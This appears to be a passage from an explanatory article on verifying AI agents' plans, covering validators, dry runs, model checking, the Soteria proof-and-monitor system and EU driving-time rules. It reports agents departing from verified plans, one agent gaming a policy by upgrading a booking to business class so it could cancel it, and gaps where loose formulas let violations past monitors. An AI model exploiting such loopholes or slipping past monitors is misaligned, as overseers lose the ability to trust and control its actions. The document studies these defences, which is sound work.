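VAL can't show that a task is impossible. It would reject every plan for such a task, but each rejection covers only one plan, and the planner could keep proposing new ones forever. If B's order were for 14 pallets, the load would come to 26, which is too many for a single trip. VAL would reject each new timetable without establishing that the order itself is the problem. Proving that no plan exists takes a planner that searches all the possibilities, or a solver that shows the constraints contradict each other.

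The paper advises designers to put a validator in front of the agent to block impossible actions. The results support this, since most failures were of a type that a validator catches. Having the same model review each action before taking it did not help. False preconditions ended 66% of attempts at possible tasks with this review and 67% without it. The paper leaves open whether agents would recover after a block. Using the study to estimate how well a validator works would also be circular. VAL made no false accepts because the PDDL files it read also defined the right answers.

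These percentages are a poor guide to current planners. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. Each configuration ran only once on each task. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reports the same weakness in a set of models that includes the more recent Gemma 4. Plans could run for an average of 3.55 actions before the first fault, on problems whose best plans averaged 9.47 actions. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% failed at the first action.

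A plan that fails at its first action does little harm even without a verifier, because nothing has happened yet. A later failure does more harm. If a lorry gets as far as A and then can't reach B, the morning is gone and B's pallets are two and a half hours from the depot.

### Dry runs

Writing preconditions and effects by hand is laborious. For software, a dry run can often use the system's own code instead of a hand-written model. The planner's actions go to a copy of the target system, or to the system's own preview function, which computes the result without making the change.

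Infrastructure teams already work this way with Terraform, a widely used tool that sets up cloud servers and networks from a written description. Its preview command compares the description with what already exists and lists everything Terraform would create, change or delete. Terraform can also export this list as structured data, which a program such as Open Policy Agent can check against a company's rules, for instance that no change may delete a production database. An AI agent's proposed change can go through the same preview and rule check.

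The server tasks of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues illustrate the idea on a small simulated system. Two servers each handle one stream of traffic and have room for three, and another stream is waiting. The task is to move everything to server 1 and switch off server 2. If the agent tries to switch off server 2 first, the simulator rejects the action because that server's load is 1 and must be 0. The correct plan is to release the stream on server 2, assign it to server 1, assign the waiting stream to server 1, and then switch off server 2. In the study, the premature shutdown ended the attempt because the researchers treated it as an unsafe act on a live system, but in a dry run the same rejection would do no harm.

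A dry run is only as reliable as its copy of the real system. The copy may hold less data, give the agent wider permissions or run an older version. A preview can also look clean while the real change fails, for example because the cloud provider caps the number of servers. Previews show direct changes more reliably than their consequences. A preview will show that a server is about to be deleted, but it may not show which other team's program depends on it. Emails and payments have no built-in preview, so a test version has to simulate them. The haulage company can't test-run the drive to B, so it has to rely on a model.

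### What the model leaves out

Missing facts can cause false accepts, as the clerk's wrong closing time did. The lorry's model doesn't include bridges, so a plan that sends the lorry under one that is too low passes every test. Durations can also be wrong. If the 2 h 15 to B came from a route finder for cars, the program will calculate a precise arrival time that no lorry can achieve.

Side effects are harder to notice. Suppose the depot loaded A's pallets first, so that B's are between them and the door. Unloading at A then means taking B's pallets off and putting them back on, which takes longer than 30 minutes. The model treats the load as a number, so it cannot represent the order of the pallets. The hospital tasks in the October study handle a similar problem correctly. Discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty, and it must be cleaned before anyone else can use it. If that model had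 left out this effect, VAL would approve a plan that put the next patient straight into the dirty bed.

The study's server model has a gap of this type. A server must be running the right service when it receives a stream of traffic, but the agent can stop that service afterwards while the traffic is still assigned. The formal goal requires the three streams to be assigned to server 1, server 1 to be on and server 2 to be off. A planner could therefore add a fifth step that stops the search service on server 1, and VAL would accept the plan even though the search traffic would then go to a server that cannot process it. The English description that the agents read specifies servers "that run search", but the formal goal omits this condition, which is the kind of translation error described in the previous section.

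That gap probably had little effect on the results, because a planner has no reason to add the extra step. Such gaps matter more when a planner looks for the cheapest plan that will pass. If the model omits the toll on a bridge, the planner will prefer the bridge. The plans that reach the verifier will then rely on the model's errors more often than a random sample of plans would.

Missing facts can also cause false rejects. If the model doesn't include a filling station on the way to B, the verifier will reject a plan that depends on stopping there. Such mistakes are easier to find, because someone usually complains when the verifier blocks a good plan. The company discovers a false accept only after the lorry has left, and then has to trace the failure to a missing precondition and add it.

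### Margins and sampled durations

The timetable gives each duration as one number, but the drive to A may not take exactly 2 h 30. The whole trip lasts 5 h 15 and has 15 minutes to spare, so a 5% overrun is enough to miss the gate.

The simplest protection is a fixed margin. If a lorry must be due at least 30 minutes before closing, the verifier rejects the 08:00 departure and accepts one at 07:45, provided that A can receive the lorry at 10:15. A stricter rule would assume the longest plausible time for every stage. With 3 hours to A, 45 minutes to unload and 2 hours 45 minutes to B, the lorry would have to leave by 07:00, and on an ordinary day it would reach B 75 minutes before closing. That plan is very safe, but a verifier that applies the stricter rule will reject many timetables that nearly always work.

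A more informative method assigns probabilities to a range of possible durations for each stage. *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning* (Brooks, Reed and colleagues, 2015) defines a plan's robustness as the likelihood that it succeeds when durations vary. The verifier can estimate robustness by drawing a random duration for each stage, running the same step-by-step check on the resulting timetable, and repeating this many times. The estimate is the share of timetables that pass.

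Suppose that on past trips each step took its planned time on average, with standard deviations of 10 minutes for each drive and 5 minutes for unloading, and that the delays are independent and roughly normally distributed. The standard deviation of the whole trip is then √(10² + 5² + 10²) = 15 minutes. This equals the spare time, so the lorry gets through the gate in about 84% of samples. A company that ran this timetable every day would find the gate locked about one day in six, even though the plan is feasible when every step takes its planned time. Leaving at 07:45 raises the chance of getting through to about 98%. An estimate from 100 samples could easily be wrong by 7 percentage points, while one from 10,000 would usually be wrong by less than 1.

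Sampling can expose problems that the gate check alone would miss. The spare 6 litres of fuel last 15 minutes of driving, so if the lorry burns fuel at the usual rate during delays, about one trip in seven will run out before reaching B. The lorry needs to start with more fuel, because leaving earlier would not prevent this.

The result depends on the assumptions about the delays. If the same bad weather slows both drives, a long delay on one is less likely to be offset by a short delay on the other. In the extreme case where the two drives always run late by the same amount, the chance of reaching the gate with an 08:00 departure falls from 84% to about 77%. More samples won't reveal whether the delays are linked, so the company has to check its records of past trips to see whether a slow morning drive tends to come before a slow afternoon one.

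## Proving that every run of a plan obeys a policy

The simulations in the previous section cover a single sequence of actions, even when they are run with thousands of different durations. A branching plan contains several sequences, and simulating one gives no information about the others.

Suppose the haulage company requires A's storekeeper to sign a delivery note before the lorry leaves for B. The planner adds a branch to the plan, so that if the storekeeper is there, the driver gets the signature and drives on. If not, the driver drives on without it, because B's gate closes at 13:30. A simulated run with the storekeeper present obeys the rule, but the plan will break it whenever the storekeeper is at lunch.

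For a plan this small, the verifier could simulate both branches, but ten such choices in a row would produce 1,024 runs. Some plans have too many runs to list, such as the airline plan from the first section, which cancels or refuses depending on how many hours ago the customer booked, which could be any number. To cover every run at once, a verifier can search a diagram of all the situations the plan can reach, or prove that a statement holds in all of them.

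### Rules about order and time

Both methods need the rules in a precise form. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. It combines ordinary facts, such as "the doors are locked", with operators that refer to later points in a run. Three of the haulage company's rules show the main patterns:

| Pattern | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The doors are locked whenever the lorry is on the road | G (on the road → doors locked) |
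| Eventually | The driver reports to the office | F (report sent) |
| Before | The storekeeper signs the note before the lorry leaves for B | (not on the road to B) U (note signed) |

G stands for "globally", F for "in the future" and U for "until". A run breaks the "always" rule as soon as the lorry moves with its doors unlocked, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Only a complete run can break the "eventually" rule, because the driver could still send the report until the run ends.

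The standard version of the logic describes runs that never end. Plans do end, so verifiers use a finite version in which anything that must "eventually" happen has to happen by the end of the plan. A formula can still be impossible to satisfy in ways its writer didn't expect. One example formula from Dantas and colleagues requires an agent to verify the output immediately after every tool call. If the verification is itself a tool call, it needs its own verification, and so on, so no finite plan that calls a tool can satisfy the rule.

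These formulas apply to each run separately. Computation tree logic, a related language, can also describe the set of possible runs. The company could use it to require that at least one run ends with the goods at B, which would rule out a plan that gives up every time. Probabilistic versions can require, for example, at least a 95% chance of success. The 08:00 timetable would fail that rule because it has only an 84% chance of reaching B's gate in time.

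### Searching a state diagram

Model checking automatically searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated property. For the lorry, the diagram can start when the driver has finished unloading at A. Each row of this table is a state, and the last column lists the arrows out of it.

| State | Situation | Doors | Note | Report | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unloaded at A | Open | Unsigned | Not sent | 2 if the storekeeper is there, 3 if not |
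| 2 | Ready to leave A | Locked | Signed | Not sent | 4 |
| 3 | Ready to leave A | Locked | Unsigned | Not sent | 5 |
| 4 | On the road to B | Locked | Signed | Not sent | 6 |
| 5 | On the road to B | Locked | Unsigned | Not sent | 7 |
| 6 | At B | Locked | Signed | Sent | End |
| 7 | At B | Locked | Unsigned | Sent | End |

The model checker starts at state 1 and follows every arrow. The lorry is on the road in states 4 and 5, and its doors are locked in both, so the "always" rule holds. Every run ends in state 6 or 7, with the report sent, so the "eventually" rule holds too. The "before" rule fails in state 5, where the lorry is on its way to B with an unsigned note. The checker then reports the route that led there, which is called a counterexample:

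1. State 1: the driver has unloaded at A.
2. State 3: the storekeeper is away, and the driver locks the doors.
3. State 5: the lorry leaves for B with the note unsigned.

VAL can also identify the step where a plan fails, but someone has to give it the run to test, whereas the model checker finds the failing run itself. A dispatcher can read this counterexample without knowing formal logic, and the planner can use it to revise the plan.

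Here the states record everything the rules depend on. When they don't, the checker builds a small state machine that detects runs that break the rule, and advances it with each step of the plan. The combined state then records both the current situation and the information about earlier steps needed to check the rule.

Suppose the planner responds to the counterexample by telling the driver to wait at A and ask again. State 3 then has an arrow back to itself and another to state 2. The lorry can no longer leave without a signature, but the storekeeper might never return, so the checker finds a run that stays in state 3 forever, and the report is never sent. Counterexamples to an "eventually" rule often consist of a route followed by a loop.

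The endless wait also violates the "before" formula, because U requires the signature to happen at some point. If the company means only that the lorry must not leave without a signature, the formula should use "weak until", which accepts the wait. The planner could then limit the wait to ten minutes, after which the driver reports the problem and stays at A until the dispatcher decides. Under the weaker formula, every run of this revised plan obeys all three rules, but in some runs B gets no goods.

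Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 facts can produce more than a million. Dantas and colleagues estimate that current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while tasks such as software engineering can take 50 to more than 500. They also describe AgentProof, a program that checks workflow diagrams from four common agent frameworks in less than a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows and violations of a rule requiring human approval in 55%. Another obstacle is that AgentProof, like most methods for checking before execution, needs a workflow laid out in advance.

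The plan also has to be turned into a diagram. Researchers have used GPT-5 to translate plans written in prose, while VeriPlan applies a model checker to schedules that a language model writes as unbranched sequences.

### A plan as states and guarded transitions

He and colleagues, at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, avoid this translation by requiring their planner to write its plan in a small formal language that resembles Python. A plan consists of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call. Some transitions also have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before the plan can take that transition.

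Their main example is the airline cancellation. The policy comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, in which the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. A mistake by the agent therefore goes straight into the database. The incorrect plan has these states:

| State | Action | What the verifier knows on arrival | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
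| Look up | Fetch the reservation | The request has a valid reservation number | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | The reservation's details | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Also the hours, which could be any possible value | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise Refused |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Hours ≤ 24 | Done |
| Done | End, task completed | The tool has returned a cancelled reservation | None |
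| Refused | End, request refused | Hours > 24 | None |

The third column is how the verifier deals with an unlimited number of runs. It doesn't choose a booking age and simulate it. For each state, it works out a condition that describes every value the plan's data could have on arrival, and it updates the condition at each transition:

condition at the next state = condition at this state ∧ guard ∧ what the tool guarantees about its result

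The symbol ∧ means "and". If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their conditions with "or". For example, in a longer version of the plan, a single condition covers every combination that leads to the Cancel state: the booking is at most 24 hours old, *or* in business class, *or* insured and being cancelled for health or weather reasons.

The guarantee about the result comes from the tool's contract, which consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition describing what the tool returns if the precondition holds. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. A contract covers only one call at a time, so rules that connect calls, such as "check this before cancelling that", belong in the policy specification.

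### What the prover has to establish

Soteria turns the plan, the contracts and the policy into logical statements. It passes them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which uses a solver to decide whether each one is true for all possible values. The statements fall into three groups.

**Contracts.** At every tool call, the condition that holds on arrival and the guard must together imply the tool's precondition. For example, the proof would fail at the payment step if a plan could reach that step with an amount of zero.

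**Progress** requires that the plan always have a next step until it reaches an end state. In the cancellation plan, the guards "hours ≤ 24" and "hours > 24" cover every value. If the planner had written "hours < 24" instead of "hours ≤ 24", the plan would have no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old. The verifier also rejects a plan containing a state that no run can reach, such as a step for bookings over 48 hours old placed after a guard that admits only newer ones. Such a state does no harm, but it suggests that the planner made a mistake.

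Every run must satisfy every rule in the specification. The verifier cannot check this from the booking data alone, because the rules refer to earlier calls. It adds records that exist only in the proof: a step counter, a log of the calls to each tool named in a rule, and a list of the tool results that contributed to each variable. The solver can then check the order of two calls by comparing their step numbers, which is ordinary arithmetic.

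### Where the cancellation proof fails

The plan lacks the flown check that the policy requires before a cancellation. As a formula, with *c* for a cancellation and *d* for a flown check, the rule is:

for every *c* there is a *d* such that step(*d*) < step(*c*), reservation(*d*) = reservation(*c*) and result(*d*) = true

A result of "true" means the customer hasn't flown any of the flights. Soteria requires this formula to hold at every end state. On the path to Refused, the plan cancels nothing, so both logs are empty and the formula holds because there is no *c* to test. On the path to Done, the plan looks up the reservation at step 0, calculates its age at step 1 and cancels at step 2. The cancellation log then has one entry and the flown-check log has none, so no *d* exists and the proof fails.

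Dafny reports the error at that end state, and Soteria tells the planner which rule failed. Adding the missing call is not enough on its own:

| Change to the plan | Logs at Done | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cancellation at step 2, no flown check | Fails |
| Check after cancelling | Cancellation at step 2, check at step 3 | Fails, because the check comes too late |
| Check before cancelling, result ignored | Check at step 1, cancellation at step 3, result true or false | Fails, because the result may be false |
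| Check first, cancel only if the result is true | Check at step 1, cancellation at step 3, result true | Holds |

A plan that ignores whether the customer has flown would pass a single test on a customer who hadn't. A proof that the plan obeys the policy fails because the verifier has to consider both cases.

Soteria can also require a value to come from a particular source. One example rule requires a refund amount to depend on reservation data. If the planner writes in an amount of its own, the list of contributing results for that variable is empty and the proof fails. This catches invented numbers but not wrong calculations, so a refund of twice the ticket price would pass because it also depends on the reservation.

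The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If the airline's records are out of date and the flown check wrongly returns "true", the proof is still valid, but the agent cancels a ticket that the customer has partly used. When a plan asks a language model to make a choice, such as selecting flights with enough seats, the proof also assumes that the selection meets its stated condition, which Soteria tests when the plan runs. Plans can't contain loops of states, so the lorry driver's plan to wait and ask again would have to list a fixed number of attempts. Soteria allows Dafny ten seconds per state, so a correct plan may remain unproved.

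### Reusing proofs of standard procedures

A customer who wants a cancellation and a refund needs two procedures, each with its own rules. For such procedures, Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans it has already verified. The planner can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the proof of the larger plan uses only the sub-plan's contract. The cancellation contract guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or unchanged.

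He and colleagues tested this on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and up to eight retries after a failed proof. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning turns produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share verified at the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%, and the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. The remaining failures were also easier to fix, because most were errors in the plan language rather than policy violations that required the planner to redesign the plan.

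Because the larger proof doesn't include the steps inside each sub-plan, it seems unable to check a rule that connects calls in different sub-plans unless the contracts cover that rule. A monitor that records the actual calls could still catch a violation.

### The monitor during execution

The proof covers only runs that follow the plan. In Soteria, a language model executes the plan, and in the usual mode it may call any tool it chooses. The model sees the plan as a flowchart, which loses branches as results rule them out. For example, when the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch leading to cancellation disappears.

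A runtime monitor guards against departures from the plan. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the record of calls already made and evaluates the policy formulas on the result. This needs no solver, because every value is now known. If the model tries to cancel without the flown check, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the check has to come first. The model then makes the check and retries the cancellation.

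For high-stakes work, Soteria has a strict mode that allows only the actions in a fully verified plan. If a customer asks to cancel one reservation and view another, the usual mode allows the extra lookup because it breaks no rule, but the strict mode blocks it because it isn't in the plan.

The monitor can't enforce every rule by blocking actions. For example, one rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Blocking the write would not help, and the monitor can only detect at the end of the run that the agent never read the file back. The plan verifier can instead reject any plan in which some path writes a file and never reads it back. The monitor also compares each tool's result with its contract and stops the run if they don't match, because the proof relied on the contract.

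### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from the τ²-Bench suite, and 43 from Toolathlon, which has long tasks involving files, documents and other software. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared Soteria with four baselines. One gave the model only the written policy. The other three added checks on each action. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge the action, AgentSpec applies fixed rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts tests conditions while the agent works.

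The main measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly without breaking any rule. The table gives Soteria's rate followed by the best baseline's rate for the same model.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
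| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

Soteria had the highest safe success rate in all 12 comparisons and broke none of the formulas. No baseline avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks. In retail, the baseline with no protection did better than the other baselines for three of the four models, so checks on individual actions had reduced the safe success rate for those models.

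Much of the gain appears to come from having a plan. Without one, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a retail request and then transferred the customer to staff. It made the expected database change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With Soteria, it made the change in all of them, because the plan specified which tool to call and when.

The Toolathlon results are weak evidence for Soteria because its lead depends on counting violations. Opus without protection completed 30.2% of these tasks if violations are ignored, compared with 18.6% for Soteria. Soteria comes out ahead only because most of the unprotected completions broke a formula. Many of the formulas for these tasks describe good working habits, such as listing a directory before writing to it, which an agent can break without doing any damage.

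The cost depends on how often Soteria writes a plan. In a conversation, it writes a new one each time the customer replies. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.34 for AgentSpec, the best baseline. With Gemini 3 Flash, Soteria cost nearly seven times as much as AgentSpec. Dividing Opus's costs by the safe success rates gives about $0.90 per successful airline task for Soteria and $0.61 for AgentSpec. In retail, Soteria cost less per successful task than the unprotected agent, at $0.71 compared with $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan serves the whole task, Opus cost $0.43 per task with Soteria and $0.97 without protection. Planning also added a median of 2.7 seconds to each turn of an airline conversation with Opus.

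Most of these figures come from a single run per task. He and colleagues separately ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but allowed only three planning retries to save money. Soteria's safe success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the ten-point lead in the table for that model may be partly due to chance. The difference in violations was more consistent: Soteria had none in any run, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

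### What each component contributed

The ablation study adds Soteria's components one at a time to show how much the proofs contributed without the monitor. It covers the 50 airline tasks and two models. Each cell gives the safe success rate and the number of violations.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44%, 13 violations | 32%, 27 violations |
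| With verification | 46%, 10 violations | 32%, 24 violations |
| With verification and sub-plans | 50%, 12 violations | 38%, 22 violations |
| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 60%, 0 violations | 62%, 0 violations |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model, probably because the executor was free to depart from the plan and did so. The monitor removed the rest. With sub-plans, about 96% of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, yet 12 violations remained without the monitor.

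The ablation adds components cumulatively and attributes all of the last improvement to the monitor. It doesn't test a monitor with an unverified plan, so it can't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. Verification plausibly adds something, because a monitor that blocks a bad action leaves the agent to find another way, while a verified plan gives it one.

### Zero violations of which rules?

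The monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, and the evaluation counts broken formulas, so the count must be zero if the software works. The evaluation shows that the agent can still complete many tasks under strict enforcement. It would show that the agent followed the airline's policy only if the formulas matched that policy.

Writing the formulas took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model wrote the first version, and the researchers corrected it by going through the policy clause by clause. They also fixed wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the final set benefited from the test tasks. A company with a new policy would not have that help. He and colleagues used 43 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks, choosing those that involved terminals, file systems and document editing,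 so the results may not carry over to the others.

Some of the published formulas are still looser than the policy. The wording in *τ²-Bench* allows a cancellation under travel insurance only if the insurance covers the reason, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of ambiguous benchmark policies, quotes the rules on compensation. Comparing these with the formulas shows what could get through:

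| Airline policy | Formula | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance must cover the reason for cancelling | Any insured booking qualifies | An insured customer cancels after a change of mind |
| $50 per passenger for a delay | $50 or $100 per passenger, whether the flight was late or cancelled | A delayed family of four gets $400 instead of $200 |
| Compensation for a delay only after the agent changes or cancels the reservation | No such condition | A customer who keeps the delayed flight gets a certificate |

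The longer example plan checks the reason for an insured cancellation. But if the planner left that check out, the verifier would approve the plan, the monitor would allow the cancellation and the evaluation would record no violation. The benchmark's own scoring would probably count a wrongful cancellation as a failed task, because it compares the final database with the expected one. Loose formulas therefore distort the safe success rates less than the violation counts.

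The 33 retail formulas have a similar gap. They omit a rule, quoted in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, that agents may call the tools for exchanging or modifying an order only once per order. The proof therefore doesn't show that a plan obeys this limit, though the shop's software may enforce it.

A formula can also match the policy's wording when the policy's meaning is unclear. In one airline task, an unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since the policy allows customers to cancel "a business flight". He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit because it expected the cancellation. The policy doesn't specify whether the customer must have booked in business class or only hold a business ticket when cancelling. It does prevent the equivalent move for insurance,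 by barring customers from adding it after booking.

Soteria's formula would not settle this either. It requires an earlier lookup that shows a business cabin, so the agent could satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade. If the airline decides that upgrades don't count, the formula could forbid a cancellation that follows a cabin change in the same run. That would still miss a customer who upgraded in an earlier conversation, unless the reservation recorded the original cabin.

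## Checking plans against the law

Before a haulage company checks a plan against the law, it has to find out which laws apply and what they currently require. If a law is unclear, the company can't rewrite it the way an airline can rewrite its own policy.

The lorry plan passed every feasibility test, with 15 minutes to spare at B. *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), available on the EU's law portal, EUR-Lex, sets the EU's limits on driving time. It covers goods vehicles with a maximum permissible mass above 3.5 tonnes, including any trailer, so it almost certainly covers a lorry carrying 22 pallets.

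### The feasible plan is unlawful

Under Article 7, a driver who has driven for 4 h 30 must take an uninterrupted break of at least 45 minutes, unless a longer rest period starts then. The driver may instead take a break of at least 15 minutes followed later by one of at least 30. The driving doesn't have to be continuous, so the two drives in the plan count together. A program can check the limit with one running total:

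1. Start with the driving time since the driver's last full break, taken from the driver's records.
2. Add the length of each drive.
3. Return to zero after a break of at least 45 minutes, or after a break of at least 30 minutes that follows an earlier one of at least 15.
4. Reject the plan if the total ever exceeds 4 h 30.

If the driver starts the day rested, the driving total is 2 h 30 on arrival at A. It reaches the 4 h 30 limit at 13:00, when the lorry is still 15 minutes from B. The plan is feasible but unlawful, because the total ends at 4 h 45.

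Adding a 45-minute break makes the plan lawful, but the lorry then arrives at 14:00, after B's gate has closed. Leaving at 07:30 satisfies both requirements, with the lorry arriving at exactly 13:30. B's staff accept any lorry inside the gate by then, but a verifier that tests for arrival *before* 13:30 would reject the plan. With the delays assumed in the section on feasibility, the lorry would also arrive too late on about half of all days. Leaving at 07:00 brings the chance of arriving in time back to about 98%.

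### Who unloads the lorry

All this assumes that the driver unloads at A, which the plan doesn't specify. The Regulation defines a break as time used only for recuperation, in which the driver does no driving or other work. Unloading is work, so it doesn't count as a break. If A's staff unload while the driver rests, the same 30 minutes do count, although they are too short to reset the total by themselves.

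| Departure | At customer A | Arrival at B | Most driving without a full break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Driver unloads for 30 min | 13:15 | 4 h 45 | Feasible, unlawful |
| 08:00 | Driver unloads, then rests for 45 min | 14:00 | 2 h 30 | Lawful, infeasible |
| 08:00 | Staff unload while driver rests for 30 min | 13:15 | 4 h 45 | Feasible, unlawful |
| 08:00 | Staff unload while driver rests for 45 min | 13:30 | 2 h 30 | Both, with no margin |
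| 07:30 | Driver unloads, then rests for 45 min | 13:30 | 2 h 30 | Both, with no margin |

The order of the breaks matters too. Suppose the driver rests for 30 minutes at A and takes another 15 on the way to B. The breaks total 45 minutes, but Article 7 allows 15 followed by 30, not 30 followed by 15. A verifier that only added up the breaks would approve this unlawful plan.

Translating the definitions literally can cause a worse error. The Regulation defines a driving period as the driving between one break and the next, and its definition of a break sets no minimum length. Taken alone, these definitions would let a five-minute pause restart the count, so the 4 h 30 limit would hardly ever apply. That reading would make the rule on split breaks pointless, and it conflicts with the preamble, which explains that the EU wanted to stop drivers from scheduling breaks in ways that let them drive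 too long without a full one. A model that translates each provision separately could easily miss these problems.

### Which law, in which version

To apply the Regulation, a verifier needs the vehicle's mass, the route and sometimes the type of load, which delivery plans rarely include. The load can matter because countries may exempt some domestic transport, such as milk collection from farms or the movement of circus equipment. Countries may also require longer breaks for journeys entirely within their territory.

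Several laws can apply to one trip. An EU directive on working time has its own break rule, which the UK's Department for Transport summarises as at least 15 minutes after six hours of work. By 13:15 the driver has worked for 5 h 15. Unloading at B would bring this to 5 h 45, which is still within the rule, but the plan would have to account for it on the way home.

The text also changes over time. The 2006 text has been amended, and EUR-Lex lists a consolidated version of 31 December 2024 as current. The UK has maintained its own version since the end of 2020. The August 2020 text of Article 7 keeps the 4 h 30 limit and the 45-minute break, but the UK's current Article 12 has new paragraphs that let a driver exceed the daily and weekly limits in exceptional circumstances. The driver may exceed them by up to an hour to get home or back to base for a weekly rest, or by up to two hours after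 a 30-minute break if the rest is a full-length one. These paragraphs don't relax Article 7. A verifier built on the 2006 text would wrongly reject some of these journeys.

Some changes to the law last only days. *Temporary exceptions submitted by EU and third countries under Article 14* lists one that Portugal granted from 6 to 18 February 2024, after stoppages in road freight in Spain and France, which raised the daily driving limit from 9 hours to 11 and the weekly limit from 56 to 60. A verifier that missed the exception would have rejected lawful plans for 13 days, and continuing to apply it after the 18th would have led to approval of unlawful plans. Each legal limit in a specification therefore needs a start date, an end date and a territory, and the verifier has to apply the limits in force on the dates of the trip rather than on the date of the check.

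### Limits that span several plans

Neither drive in the lorry plan breaks the 4 h 30 limit by itself. A driver may also drive at most 9 hours a day (10 hours on up to two days a week), 56 hours a week, and 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks.

The lorry plan uses 4 h 45 of the 9-hour daily limit. It ends at B, but driving back the same day also counts, and a return of more than 4 h 15 would break the limit. A driver who has already driven for more than 51 h 15 that week can't lawfully make the trip. Two plans for the same driver may each be lawful but together break the weekly limit, so the verifier also has to count the driving in plans it has already approved. If the driver works for a second company, some of the hours are in that company's records. The Regulation requires such drivers to give each employer the information it needs.

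### An exception that needs judgement

Without a break, the driver reaches the limit at 13:00, 15 minutes from B. Article 12 allows a driver to exceed the limit to reach "a suitable stopping place", but only as far as the safety of people, the vehicle or its load requires, and only if road safety doesn't suffer. Could the original plan rely on this exception?

B's yard may well be a suitable place to stop. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the last 15 minutes are necessary for safety, which depends on the lay-bys along the road, the load and the state of the driver. The exception also seems meant for drivers already on the road, since they must record their reason by the time they stop. Article 10 supports this reading, because it requires a haulage company to organise work so that drivers can comply, and it requires contractually agreed timetables to respect the Regulation.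 A timetable that includes a planned breach would hardly meet these requirements.

A cautious verifier would therefore never use Article 12 to approve a plan, and would leave the exception to the driver. This has little downside, because a planner can nearly always add a break or schedule an earlier departure.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a provision such as "45 minutes" a rule, because legislators fix its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as "suitable stopping place", gets its content only when an official or a court judges what somebody did. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make sense for conduct that recurs often. Driving is an example, and according to the preamble to the 2006 Regulation, the "broad terms" of its predecessor caused difficulties in applying and enforcing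 it.

For a verifier, legal conditions are either decidable or matters of judgement. A fixed procedure can settle a decidable condition from stated facts alone, while a judgement condition needs interpretation. One sentence of law may contain both. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material.

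A verifier that treats a condition requiring judgement as decidable will accept some plans it should reject. For example, a program that searches disclosures for a mention of a conflict will pass every disclosure that contains one, however inadequate. Nobody will notice these errors, because the verdicts look the same as correct ones. The opposite mistake is to treat a decidable condition as a matter of judgement, for instance by sending a date comparison to a language model. This costs money and the model may get the arithmetic wrong, but the company can see the expense.

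### Can language models sort the conditions?

A person can sort the conditions in one regulation by hand. An agent in banking or healthcare may face thousands of rules, so its developers are likely to leave the sorting to a language model. Rhodes tested this on 832 conditions:

| Source | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Writing instructions that a program can check | 120 |
| Open-ended questions about the quality of an answer | 80 |
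| EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems | 175 |
| Guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers | 56 |
| Rules for an AI agent that a lender had deployed | 73 |
| Artificial rules with known labels | 328 |

Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled every condition as decidable or as needing judgement. Repeating this with reworded instructions and conditions produced about 22,000 labels.

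Rhodes measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For the two most opposed models, the published counts allow the calculation. They cover the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA:

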